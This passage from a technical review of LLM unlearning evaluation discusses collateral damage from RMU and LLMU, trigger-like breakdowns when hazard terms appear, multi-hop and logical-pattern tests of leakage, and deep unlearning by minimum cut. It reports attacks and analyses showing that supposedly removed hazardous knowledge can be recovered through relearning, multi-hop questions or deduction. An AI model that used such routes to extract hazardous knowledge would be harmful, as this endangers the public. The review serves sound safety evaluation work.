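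The average does not show how uneven the damage is. If 48 answers scored 1 and the overall mean was 4.50, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, not far below the original model's 7.85. RMU seems to leave many answers nearly as good as before and turn the rest into gibberish. For LLMU, the same calculation gives about 5.0 for the answers that did not score 1, compared with an original average of 7.26, so LLMU also makes many of those answers worse.

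The figure comes from a single checkpoint, so how far it applies to other RMU models is unknown. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the weights, and the adjacent score averaged 5.24 with a standard deviation of 2.05.

The LLMU checkpoints also show that removing the last few harmful answers can sharply lower the adjacent score. Between steps 600 and 740, the share of harmful answers fell from 4% (two out of 50) to zero, while the adjacent score halved. For hazardous knowledge, those two answers might matter a great deal, but a developer who reported only the final checkpoint would miss the tradeoff.

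### Free text and multiple choice as detectors of damage

Ko and colleagues use free-text questions because they suspect that multiple-choice tests overestimate how much a model retains. Their RMU results suggest that a question's topic matters more than its format. MT-Bench also uses free-text answers, and the score on it fell by only 4%. Multiple-choice questions detected the damage when they covered an affected subject. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU virology to the level of guessing.

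Format matters more for methods that damage a model's writing in general. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each with both multiple-choice and free-text questions. On harmless tasks, it found negative preference optimisation comparable to RMU on multiple choice but much worse at following written instructions and solving maths problems in free text. "Comparable" seems generous, though, because the uncompressed models in the paper's compression experiment scored 46% on MMLU with negative preference optimisation and 60% with RMU. Part of the damage was therefore already visible in multiple choice.

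Their analysis of the models' outputs shows how the rest can escape notice. A multiple-choice test usually compares the scores a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and ignores every other token. After negative preference optimisation, all four letters had similarly low scores, and the highest-scoring tokens were gibberish. Such a model can't write a sentence, but the test still counts the highest-scoring of the four letters as its answer. RMU kept the scores closer to the original model's and mostly changed the order of the letters.

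Free-text answers can also reveal incomplete removal. Fan and colleagues measured how often a model's free-text answer to a WMDP question implied the correct one. The rate was 70% for the original model, 2% after negative preference optimisation, 16% after RMU and 38% after ELM. Multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same after negative preference optimisation (28%) and RMU (27%). The 16% for RMU is not clear evidence of remaining knowledge, because the example that Fan and colleagues print includes the four options in the question, so some of these answers could be lucky guesses. The 2% for negative preference optimisation probably reflects broken writing at least as much as successful forgetting.

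Free-text grades therefore need interpretation too. Ko and colleagues scored relevance, accuracy, completeness, fluency and consistency separately, each out of 5. On the adjacent questions, RMU lowered all five scores by about two points. Losing specific facts would lower accuracy more than fluency, so the similar drops look more like a breakdown in the model's writing whenever certain topics come up.

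### Harmless questions in hazardous company

Multiple-choice tests can detect that kind of breakdown if the prompt mentions something related to the removed topic. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that putting keywords from the forget set into the wrong answer options can severely reduce accuracy on retain-set questions. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% for RMU and by an average of 43% for six methods based on preference optimisation, even though replacing a wrong option with an irrelevant one should, if anything, make a question easier.

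Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA$^2$*, varied how the hazardous context appears. These are accuracies on harmless questions, in per cent:

| Method | Ordinary MMLU | Forget-set term in the question | Hazard-related cue before the question | WMDP question before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 29.4 |
| RMU+LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 24.6 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 43.0 |

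RA², their own method, moves the activations for forget-set text towards nearby activations from the retain set, whereas RMU moves them in a random direction. Even RA² lost almost 14 points when a WMDP question came first. Some of that drop may come from the confusing prompt, but most of RMU's 27-point loss probably does not.

In one example, the RMU model correctly names chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question follows a preface that mentions biosecurity, the model answers with gibberish. The model still has the fact, so at least some knowledge holes occur because the model fails to access knowledge, not because it has lost it.

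Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Many of the tokens that RMU ties to its random target vector also occur in harmless text, where they can set off the same response. If this explanation is right, a longer target vector should make the model more fragile, and Dang and colleagues found that it did when they varied the length. The explanation also fits the uneven grades on the adjacent questions, where an answer either stayed nearly intact or collapsed, but nobody has tested whether particular words caused those collapses.

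They also tried to prevent the problem by adding small random noise to the retain-set targets during unlearning, which makes the model less sensitive to stray terms. This recovered 34% of RMU's lost accuracy and left its WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores stable.

### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes after finding them. Both attempts used LLMU, so they don't show directly what would happen with RMU.

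In the one-shot repair, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the questions they had found. One version trained it on good answers by ordinary gradient descent, and the other trained it to match the original model's output probabilities. They then ran a new search on each repaired model.

| Model | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions | Latent questions used in the repair | Latent questions found afterwards |
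|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 | |
| Repaired by gradient descent | 10% | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Repaired by matching the original | 90% | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both repairs brought the adjacent answers back to their original quality, but the models had just trained on those questions. The repair that matched the original model also restored nearly all the harmful answers, though none of the repair questions asked for them. The unlearning seems to have been a shallow change that a little training in the opposite direction could undo. Li and colleagues similarly found that further training restored a model's cybersecurity score.

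The iterative repair restarted from the original model. Ko and colleagues put 600 latent and 100 adjacent questions into the retain set, repeated the unlearning until no harmful answers remained, searched for new holes, and added some of those to the retain set for the next round. Over three rounds, the adjacent score went from 3.45 to 6.15, then to 2.45 and 4.66. LLMU runs vary so much that these swings may be mostly chance. On the 600 latent questions they had tried to protect in the first round, the average grade rose only from 1.11 to 2.25.

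They conclude that repairs either bring back harmful content or create new holes. Their evidence that harmful answers return is strong. Their evidence for new holes is weaker because of the selection effect. A new search will find failures in almost any model, and those failures may have existed before the repair. Showing that a hole is new would require checking that the model could answer the question before the repair.

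*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in models that process images as well as text. Its harmless prompts copy the structure of the harmful answers, such as step-by-step instructions, but are about subjects like cooking and gardening. RMU lowered answer quality on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, while scores on two of three general tests stayed about the same. This supports the idea that the effect of unlearning depends on how text is written as well as its topic. The paper's remedy shields common phrasing patterns from the forget loss. On LLaVA it restored quality to 7.07 with no harmful answers, but on Qwen2.5-VL-3B the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% before unlearning to 80% afterwards.

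### Predicting damage from internal features

Ko and colleagues suggest that future work should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it in advance. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a method that takes a step in this direction by comparing the internal features of the original and unlearned models. It doesn't need the forget set or any test questions.

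MNEME runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a small network to represent each pair of activations with a few of roughly 100,000 features, and to reconstruct the pair from those features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the vector is much shorter for the unlearned model, unlearning has probably weakened that feature. A language model is given the texts that activate the feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and assigns a subject label.

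Kassem and colleagues applied RMU to three models and checked how well these labels matched the MMLU subjects where accuracy had fallen. MNEME's accuracy was 96% on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% on Zephyr-7B and 92% on Llama-3-8B, although the abstract gives "up to 95%". Choosing subjects at random was 47% accurate. GPT-4o also did much worse than MNEME when used to predict which subjects were related to the removed material.

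The scoring may overstate how well MNEME works. In a parallel test on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, both baselines had 100% precision and accuracy equal to their recall, which is possible only if every subject in the test was damaged. If that was also true of the WMDP test, a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. But MNEME had 92% accuracy and 63% recall in the insecure-code test, which doesn't fit that pattern, so the comparison with the baselines is hard to interpret.

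MMLU is also a limited standard for judging MNEME. It can confirm that the model got worse at a whole subject such as virology, but not that MNEME finds the holes that MMLU misses. The adjacent questions would be a stricter test. Researchers could use MNEME to predict which of the 105 questions the RMU model will fail, then compare the predictions with the 48 failures.

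## Multi-hop questions from MQuAKE to Leak-Resistant Unlearning

Ko and colleagues looked for collateral damage, whereas multi-hop questions can reveal incomplete removal. A model that no longer answers a direct question may still use the same fact to reach another answer. Editing researchers developed these questions to check that a model applies a new fact when answering questions that depend on it. Unlearning researchers then reused the data to check whether a model still uses a fact it was supposed to forget.

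### How MQuAKE tests an edit

If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests edits with questions like this, which resemble the compositionality questions in RippleEdits but have up to four hops.

MQuAKE builds its questions from a small Wikidata graph with 37 relations and the most common fifth of the entities. Each question follows a chain of two, three or four linked facts, and GPT-3.5 wrote three wordings of it. An edited model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. Over 9,000 cases use false edits, and another 1,868 use facts that really changed. Later studies mostly use a sample of 3,000 false-edit cases, with 1,000 for each chain length.

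MQuAKE has three scores. Edit-wise accuracy is the share of edited facts that the model gives when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of multi-hop questions it answers correctly.

Edited models usually recalled the new facts but failed the multi-hop questions that depended on them. GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly before any edit. After MEMIT edits, it gave the new correct answer to only 7.0%.

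MQuAKE also proposes MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list. The model splits a question into subquestions, tentatively answers each one, and checks each answer against the most relevant edit in the list.

### Errors in the dataset

About a third of the 3,000-case sample has wrong answers when all its edits apply at once. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found 998 cases in which an edit from one case changes a fact that another case relies on. They removed these and published the remaining 2,002. The MQuAKE team later released its own corrected sample.

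*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a fuller audit, reports that "up to 33% or 76%" of MQuAKE is corrupted. The 33% comes from the conflict just described. The 76% applies to the real-change cases when a researcher edits 100 of them and also tests the unedited ones. The original protocol tested only edited cases, so the 76% is not evidence against the original results.

Another error matters more for unlearning. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from Albert Mohler, an American theologian, to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three questions ask about Mohler's own religion. A model that had completely forgotten his employer could still answer correctly, and an unlearning test would wrongly count a correct answer as evidence of incomplete removal.

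These errors hardly affect the main finding about editing. When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran MEND on Llama-2-7B, editing 100 cases at a time, it scored 7.2% on the original sample and 7.7% on the cleaned one. But the errors lowered the scores of stronger methods. The score of GWalk, a method from Zhong and colleagues that looks up edits in a graph, rose from 36% to 57% on the corrected data, while MeLLo's stayed between 14% and 15%.

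### Reusing the chains for deletion

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, turned MQuAKE into an unlearning test. They discarded the edits, kept the original facts and divided them into a forget set and a retain set. A multi-hop question belongs to the forget set if its chain includes at least one forgotten fact. Their main score, probing accuracy, is the share of questions for which the right answer ranks first among the model's predictions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after unlearning 5% of the facts:

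| Method | Forget set, direct | Forget set, multi-hop | Retain set, direct | Retain set, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.1% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 66.8% | 88.3% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Negative preference optimisation with retain-set training | 66.8% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |

Gradient ascent alone made the model unusable, as the retain-set columns show. When retain-set training was added, the model lost about a third of the direct answers but only 8 to 10 points on multi-hop questions.

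Choi and colleagues conclude that a model can often still answer multi-hop questions that depend on a fact it has unlearned. Weak unlearning alone cannot explain this. If the model could answer a multi-hop question only when it could also state the forgotten fact directly, its multi-hop accuracy could not exceed about 67%, assuming the facts in the chains are typical of the forget set. Its accuracy was 90% after negative preference optimisation, so it answered at least 23% of the questions without being able to state the forgotten fact directly.

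The model could also reach the right answer by a lucky guess. Asked which continent the home country of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club, is on, the original model placed the club in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe". *PokeMQA* (2023), a paper on an editing method, introduced a stricter score called hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. In an unlearning test, this check would keep lucky answers from counting as remaining knowledge, but it works only when the model writes out its steps.

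Choi and colleagues also increased the forget set from 1% to 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell on multi-hop questions the model should no longer answer, but it fell similarly on questions it should still answer. They therefore suspected general damage to the model and did not count the drop as better unlearning.

Their remedy, MUNCH, checks each step of a multi-hop question. GPT-4o splits the question into subquestions, and the original model answers them. The unlearned model then rates how improbable each answer is, and if any answer is too improbable, the system replies that it doesn't know. Adding MUNCH to gradient ascent with retain-set training lowered multi-hop accuracy from 88.3% to 6.8% on the forget set and from 93.0% to 80.5% on retained questions.

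MUNCH is a filter, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase the knowledge from the weights. The system has to run the original model and store a list of forgotten facts, which it uses to catch obvious matches. A company could run MUNCH behind a chatbot, but it offers no protection for a model whose weights are public.

MQuAKE's questions are fixed, so some may concern facts that a given model never knew. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build the questions from the model's own knowledge. They ask the original model about a person such as Stephen King, turn its answers into triples, and repeat this for each new person, book or place it mentions. The resulting graph gives direct questions, such as who wrote *The Shining*, and multi-hop ones, such as who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. They test the unlearned model only on questions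 the original could answer, and check for collateral damage by asking about facts one and two links from the forgotten ones.

Shah and colleagues also examined activations to see why multi-hop questions still work after unlearning. The model mostly processed direct questions through one dominant route, which unlearning disrupted. It often processed multi-hop questions through other routes that stayed intact. This would explain the gap that Choi and colleagues found, even if no guessing was involved.

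### Six patterns of reasoning

Most multi-hop tests of unlearning use chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, added five other patterns from logic. Their own illustrations all start from the fact "The apple is red". Here is a simple question of each kind about that fact:

| Pattern | How it works | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follows a chain of facts | Is the apple's colour warm or cool? | Warm |
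| Modus ponens | Applies a rule to a case | Red fruit goes in the left basket. Where does the apple go? | The left basket |
| Modus tollens | Reasons back from a consequence that is false | Everything in the box is green. Could the apple be in the box? | No |
| Leibniz's law | Uses another name for the same thing | What colour is the fruit of *Malus domestica*? | Red |
| Conjunctive composition | Finds what two things share | What colour do the apple and a ripe strawberry have in common? | Red |
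| Disjunctive syllogism | Eliminates the alternatives | Which is neither green nor yellow: the lime, the banana or the apple? | The apple |

A model that had forgotten the apple's colour could still answer the last question correctly by ruling out the lime and the banana.

Qian and colleagues generated such questions from the Wikidata facts in MQuAKE and from the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4o wrote the questions, with instructions not to mention the forgotten fact. A second language model then split each question back into single facts, and the researchers discarded any question whose facts did not match the original pair.

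They score each pattern by forget quality:

$$
\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}
$$

Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of the direct MQuAKE questions correctly. If unlearning lowered that to 64.7%, forget quality would be 1 − 64.7/82.9, or 22%. A value of 100% means no correct answers remain, and a negative value means accuracy rose. Dividing by the original accuracy makes scores comparable between easy question types and harder ones, such as multi-hop questions, where the model started at only 65.8%.

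Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models. These are some of the forget-quality scores, in per cent:

| Question type | Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | Llama-3.1-8B, negative preference optimisation | Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | Qwen3-14B, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| Hypothetical syllogism | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| Modus ponens | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | 31.5 |
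| Modus tollens | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| Leibniz's law | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 19.0 |
| Conjunctive composition | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 10.8 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 14.3 |

The RMU version of Llama seems to have forgotten little when tested with modus ponens questions (6.8%) but most of the material when tested with conjunctive ones (87.9%). On Qwen3-14B the order is reversed, with conjunctive questions showing the least forgetting. A multi-hop test is also not always stricter than a direct one. Chain questions, the usual multi-hop test, showed less forgetting than direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and more in the other eight.

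Qian and colleagues take low forget quality on a reasoning pattern as a sign that knowledge leaks through it. But some of their questions can be answered without the forgotten fact. One modus tollens question gives the premises that all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and that a certain person won't, then asks what follows. Someone who has never heard of Harry Potter can conclude that this person is not Dumbledore's student. A modus ponens question asks what Harry does "as a Quidditch Seeker", which reveals that he is one.

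This may also explain some negative scores. Attention-Shifting, a method that reduces attention to important words in the forget set, scored −54.8% on Llama's modus ponens questions. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about the forgotten facts, so the method probably changed how the model answers such questions.

Three human annotators gave samples of the questions average scores above 98 out of 100 for splitting correctly into their underlying facts. They did not check whether someone could answer a question without knowing those facts. Replacing the names with invented ones would be an easy test, because if a model still answers a question correctly, the question doesn't depend on the forgotten fact.

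Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, because it may be based on as few as 50 questions per pattern. Qian and colleagues do not state which dataset the table covers. It may be the novels, because they report 93.0% forget quality for one method, PALU, on MQuAKE with Llama, while PALU's highest value for Llama in the table is 80.6%. The paper gives both 50 and 100 questions per pattern for the novels, and 500 for MQuAKE. With 50 questions, forget quality has a standard error of roughly ten points, so the gap between 6.8% and 22.0% could be chance, but the gap between 6.8% and 87.9% is too large for that.

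Attempts to recover the removed knowledge succeeded at least partly against all six methods, and often more on multi-hop questions than on direct ones.

### What a failed two-hop question can mean

A model can fail a two-hop question because it has lost the target fact, lost the second fact, or become worse at combining facts. All three raise forget quality, but only the first is successful unlearning, and the other two are collateral damage.

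Let a be the model's accuracy on the target fact, b its accuracy on the second fact, and c the share of questions it gets right when it knows both. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, and lucky answers are rare, then

$$
\text{expected two-hop accuracy}=a\times b\times c
$$

If unlearning lowers only a, accuracy on chain questions falls in the same proportion as accuracy on direct questions, and the two have the same forget quality. Applying this to the Llama results gives:

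| Method | Direct accuracy kept | Chain accuracy kept | Chain ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 28.0% | 17.2% | 0.61 |
| RMU | 78.0% | 67.0% | 0.86 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28.1% | 39.4% | 1.40 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation removed the direct answers equally well. Gradient ascent's apparent advantage on chain questions may partly reflect damage to the second facts or to reasoning, since its ratio of 0.61 means that its chain accuracy was 39% lower than the loss of the target facts would predict. The ratio of 1.40 for negative preference optimisation points to incomplete removal or guessing, since the model answered more chain questions correctly than its direct answers would predict.

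These ratios are only a rough guide. Interpreting them requires assuming that the second fact was not in the forget set, and a leak and collateral damage could cancel out to give a ratio near 1. Accuracy on the second facts would help separate the causes, but Qian and colleagues do not report it.

In an editing study, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on each hop. They used ROME on GPT-J to edit the first fact in 240 two-hop questions. The edited model correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about the first fact and 90.8% of those about the second. If success on the two hops were independent, it would correctly answer 84.0% of the two-hop questions, but it answered only 28.3%.

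That gap does not depend on the independence assumption. The model missed 7.5% of the first facts and 9.2% of the second, so it recalled both in at least 83.3% of cases. In at least 55% of cases, it recalled both facts and still gave the wrong answer. Some of this weakness probably predates the edit, since the unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5% of MQuAKE's questions correctly.

Multi-hop accuracy also depends on which layers are edited. He and colleagues told the model to answer without writing out its steps, so it had to combine the facts internally. Models tend to work out the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones. If an edit stores the second fact in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer when it starts the second hop. When He and colleagues edited the second fact in layer 5, two-hop accuracy was 3.9%. Writing the same fact into six layers raised it to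 39.8%, but locality on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

In an unlearning test, this failure to combine two known facts would look like success. A few additional questions can separate the possible causes:

| Control | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Ask for the target fact directly, in several wordings | Whether the model can still state it |
| Ask for the second fact alone, naming the entity that links the two | Whether unlearning damaged the second fact |
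| Ask two-hop questions made only of retained facts that the model still knows | Whether it has become worse at combining facts |
| State the target fact in the prompt and repeat the two-hop question | Whether the missing target alone caused the failure |
| Ask the question without naming its starting point | How often the model can guess the answer |

The fourth control is especially useful because, if the model answers correctly under it, the model still knows the second fact and can still reason with it. Dong and colleagues used a similar check in knowledge editing, adding missing Wikidata facts to the prompt.

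Qian and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to check whether unlearning damaged reasoning. Llama kept 99.2% of its original score after RMU but only 49.9% after PALU. This test can reveal a broken model, but many of its tasks include the necessary information in the question, so it could miss a model that still reasons well about a text but can no longer combine facts from memory. The retained multi-hop questions that Choi and colleagues used are a closer test of that ability.

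A researcher should also apply the controls to each question separately. If the model gets half the second facts wrong, an average can't show whether those facts belong to the two-hop questions it failed. A failed two-hop question is good evidence of removal only if the model also fails the direct question, still knows the second fact, and answers correctly once the prompt supplies the target.

### No multi-hop test for hazardous knowledge

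All these results come from novels or from facts about celebrities and other well-known subjects. No published benchmark appears to use multi-hop questions to test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Shah et al. and Qian et al. both list WMDP as having no multi-hop questions.

Newer extensions of WMDP add other tests. Besides asking safe neighbouring questions, Diamant and colleagues measured how much hazardous knowledge they could recover from unlearned models. Llama-3-8B models treated with RMU and SimNPO both scored about 25% on WMDP biology when asked directly. After the most successful recovery attempt, the RMU model scored 28% and the SimNPO model 60%. The recovery test reveals incomplete removal that the standard score misses, but it does not test whether a model can combine a hazardous fact with others. The RMU model's low score after recovery may also partly reflect general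 damage, since it had lost 20 points on MMLU.

*BLUR* (2025) comes closer in form because it puts a question about removed knowledge and a harmless question into the same prompt. It found that unlearned models then give much less of the answer to the harmless question. But the two questions are independent, so the model doesn't need one answer to find the other.

A multi-hop version of WMDP would need a record of the facts behind each question. MQuAKE gets these from Wikidata, but WMDP has only questions and answer options, and much hazardous knowledge doesn't fit into triples. Experts would have to choose a removed fact, pair it with a harmless one, and write a question about each fact and another that combines them. They would also need pairs of harmless facts of similar difficulty to check the model's reasoning. About 200 questions of each kind would be enough to make a ten-point gap in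 accuracy twice its standard error.

Such a test would be expensive, since Shah and colleagues put the cost of creating WMDP at more than $200,000. It would also be partly secret, because linked facts could be more useful to an attacker than isolated ones. The experts could reduce this risk by choosing combined questions with harmless answers, but the direct questions about the removed facts would still have to stay private. The fourth control would need the same care, because it puts a removed fact into the prompt.

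Researchers could avoid the need for secrecy by inventing a field of science. They could make up organisms and their properties, as TOFU does with authors, train a model on them and publish every question. They could also train a reference model without the forget set. But invented organisms would have few connections to real biology, and those connections are probably what makes hazardous knowledge hard to remove cleanly.

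## Deep unlearning and facts that can be deduced from what the model keeps

An unlearned model may still use a forgotten fact in multi-hop answers, and it may also keep enough related facts for someone to deduce the forgotten one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Camila Flores, an invented person whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets both answers from the model can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

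### Superficial, deep and minimal deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues start with the set K of facts that the model knows and a set R of rules. One rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it when the rules are applied any number of times. With k for the target fact and U for the facts that a method actually removes, the definitions are:

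$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{superficial:}\quad & k\in U \ \text{ but } \ k\in\Omega(K\setminus U,R)\\
\text{deep:}\quad & k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R)\\
\text{minimal deep:}\quad & k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R) \ \text{ and } \ k\in\Omega(K\setminus U',R)\ \text{ for every } U'\subsetneq U
\end{aligned}
$$

Superficial unlearning removes a target fact but leaves other facts from which it can be deduced, while deep unlearning leaves no way to deduce it. Deep unlearning is minimal if restoring any one of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. These definitions apply whether or not the model can combine the facts itself, because a user could.

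### The smallest set of facts to remove

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are brother and sister in the Harry Potter novels. Suppose a model should forget that they are siblings, but also knows seven other facts about the family. Those seven facts give five ways to deduce the answer:

| Way to deduce it | Facts needed |
|---|---|
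| Same father | Arthur is Ron's father. Arthur is Ginny's father. |
| Same mother | Molly is Ron's mother. Molly is Ginny's mother. |
| Same brother | Fred is Ron's brother. Fred is Ginny's brother. |
| Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother | Arthur is Ron's father. Arthur is married to Molly. Molly is Ginny's mother. |
| Ron's mother is married to Ginny's father | Molly is Ron's mother. Molly is married to Arthur. Arthur is Ginny's father. |

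The model has to forget at least one fact from every row. The top three rows have no facts in common, so it must forget at least three. Three can be enough, because nothing connects Ron to Ginny if the model forgets who his father, mother and brother are. Forgetting who Ginny's father, mother and brother are works equally well.

Removing one fact from each of the top three rows doesn't always work, though. If Ron's father, Ginny's mother and Ron's brother are removed, the target can still be deduced from the fact that Ron's mother is married to Ginny's father. Removing the marriage as well blocks this deduction. These four facts are also a minimal set by Wu and colleagues' definition, because restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. A minimal set is therefore not always the smallest one. This family has eight minimal sets, four with three supporting facts and four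 with four.

All the supporting facts are true and harmless. To forget one fact completely here, the model must also forget at least three others, and each of those losses is collateral damage by the usual standard of locality.

### Recall, accuracy and the first results

Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing what it removed with the minimal set U\* that it came closest to removing:

$$
\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad
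\text{accuracy}=\text{share of the facts outside that } U^* \text{ that the model still knows}
$$

Suppose a method removes the target fact and the facts about who Ron's father and mother are. The closest minimal set also contains the fact about Ron's brother, so recall is three out of four, or 75%. Accuracy is 100% because the model keeps everything else, but the target can still be deduced from the two facts about Fred. The target can be deduced whenever recall is below 100%, because any removed set that blocks every deduction contains a minimal set, so its recall is 100%.

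Finding the exact best-matching minimal set can be too slow, so Wu and colleagues generated a random sample of minimal sets for each target. More than half of their targets had 6 to 17 different minimal sets. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, has 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four models on it, the largest with eight billion parameters, and then removed 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods.

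No combination of method and model reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 80% was 77%, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 facts it could have kept in order to remove one. Removing only the target fact was easier, and gradient ascent did it with little other damage. Losses were larger among facts close to the target. At the required recall, the two Llama models retained over 80% of the biographical facts after gradient ascent, but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

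An 80% threshold is generous, since the target can still be deduced at that level. But some of the required removals may have been unnecessary. Read literally, two of the ten printed rules for deducing that someone is a person's child also apply to a son-in-law or daughter-in-law. If the experiments used those rules, the methods had to block invalid deductions.

### Choosing the facts by a minimum cut

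A real model's confidence varies from fact to fact, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, attach a confidence level to each triple. Wang and colleagues use such confidence levels to decide which supporting facts to remove.

Their method, DUMIC, first searches for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. It asks the model about related people and things, and also reads further candidates from the model's internal activations. A language model then discards chains that don't really support the target. Finally, DUMIC chooses the set C of facts that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost:

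$$
C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)
$$

where u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. If the model is 90% sure of each fact about Ron's parents and brother but only 60% sure of the matching facts about Ginny, removing Ron's costs 2.7 and removing Ginny's costs 1.8. DUMIC would remove Ginny's.

This is a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. It is easier than the general problem because it treats each deduction as a chain from subject to object. Some deductions don't have this form, such as those by elimination that Qian and colleagues tested. Confidence is also a poor measure of a fact's value, since removing an obscure but useful fact would carry only a small penalty.

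Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model they chose the 100 known facts from the Harry Potter novels with the most supporting chains. They compared removing only the targets, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with the facts chosen by the minimum cut. These are the results for two of their five unlearning methods, in per cent:

| Model and method | Facts removed | Supporting chains broken | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning |
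|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| | All supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| | Minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen, negative preference optimisation with retain-set training | Targets only | 55.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| | All supporting facts | 94.7 | 61.3 | 88.2 |
| | Minimum cut | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
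| | All supporting facts | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Minimum cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemma, negative preference optimisation with retain-set training | Targets only | 38.7 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| | All supporting facts | 99.9 | 19.6 | 66.2 |
| | Minimum cut | 58.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 |

A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise it counts as partly broken, depending on how far the model's lowest confidence along the chain has fallen. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 90.0% on the reasoning test and Gemma scored 81.4%.

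The minimum cut usually gives the better compromise. With negative preference optimisation on Qwen, it broke nearly as many chains as removing everything did, but left far more neighbouring answers unchanged. On Gemma, it left much more of the supporting knowledge in place.

Gradient ascent gave Gemma a perfect score by breaking the model, which then failed every reasoning question. Its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

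Using gradient ascent to remove only the target facts also broke about 80% of Qwen's supporting chains, although the facts in those chains were not targets. The chain score counts this as success, but a locality test would count it as collateral damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that target-only unlearning gives an illusion of forgetting, and their results support this better for Gemma than for Qwen after gradient ascent.

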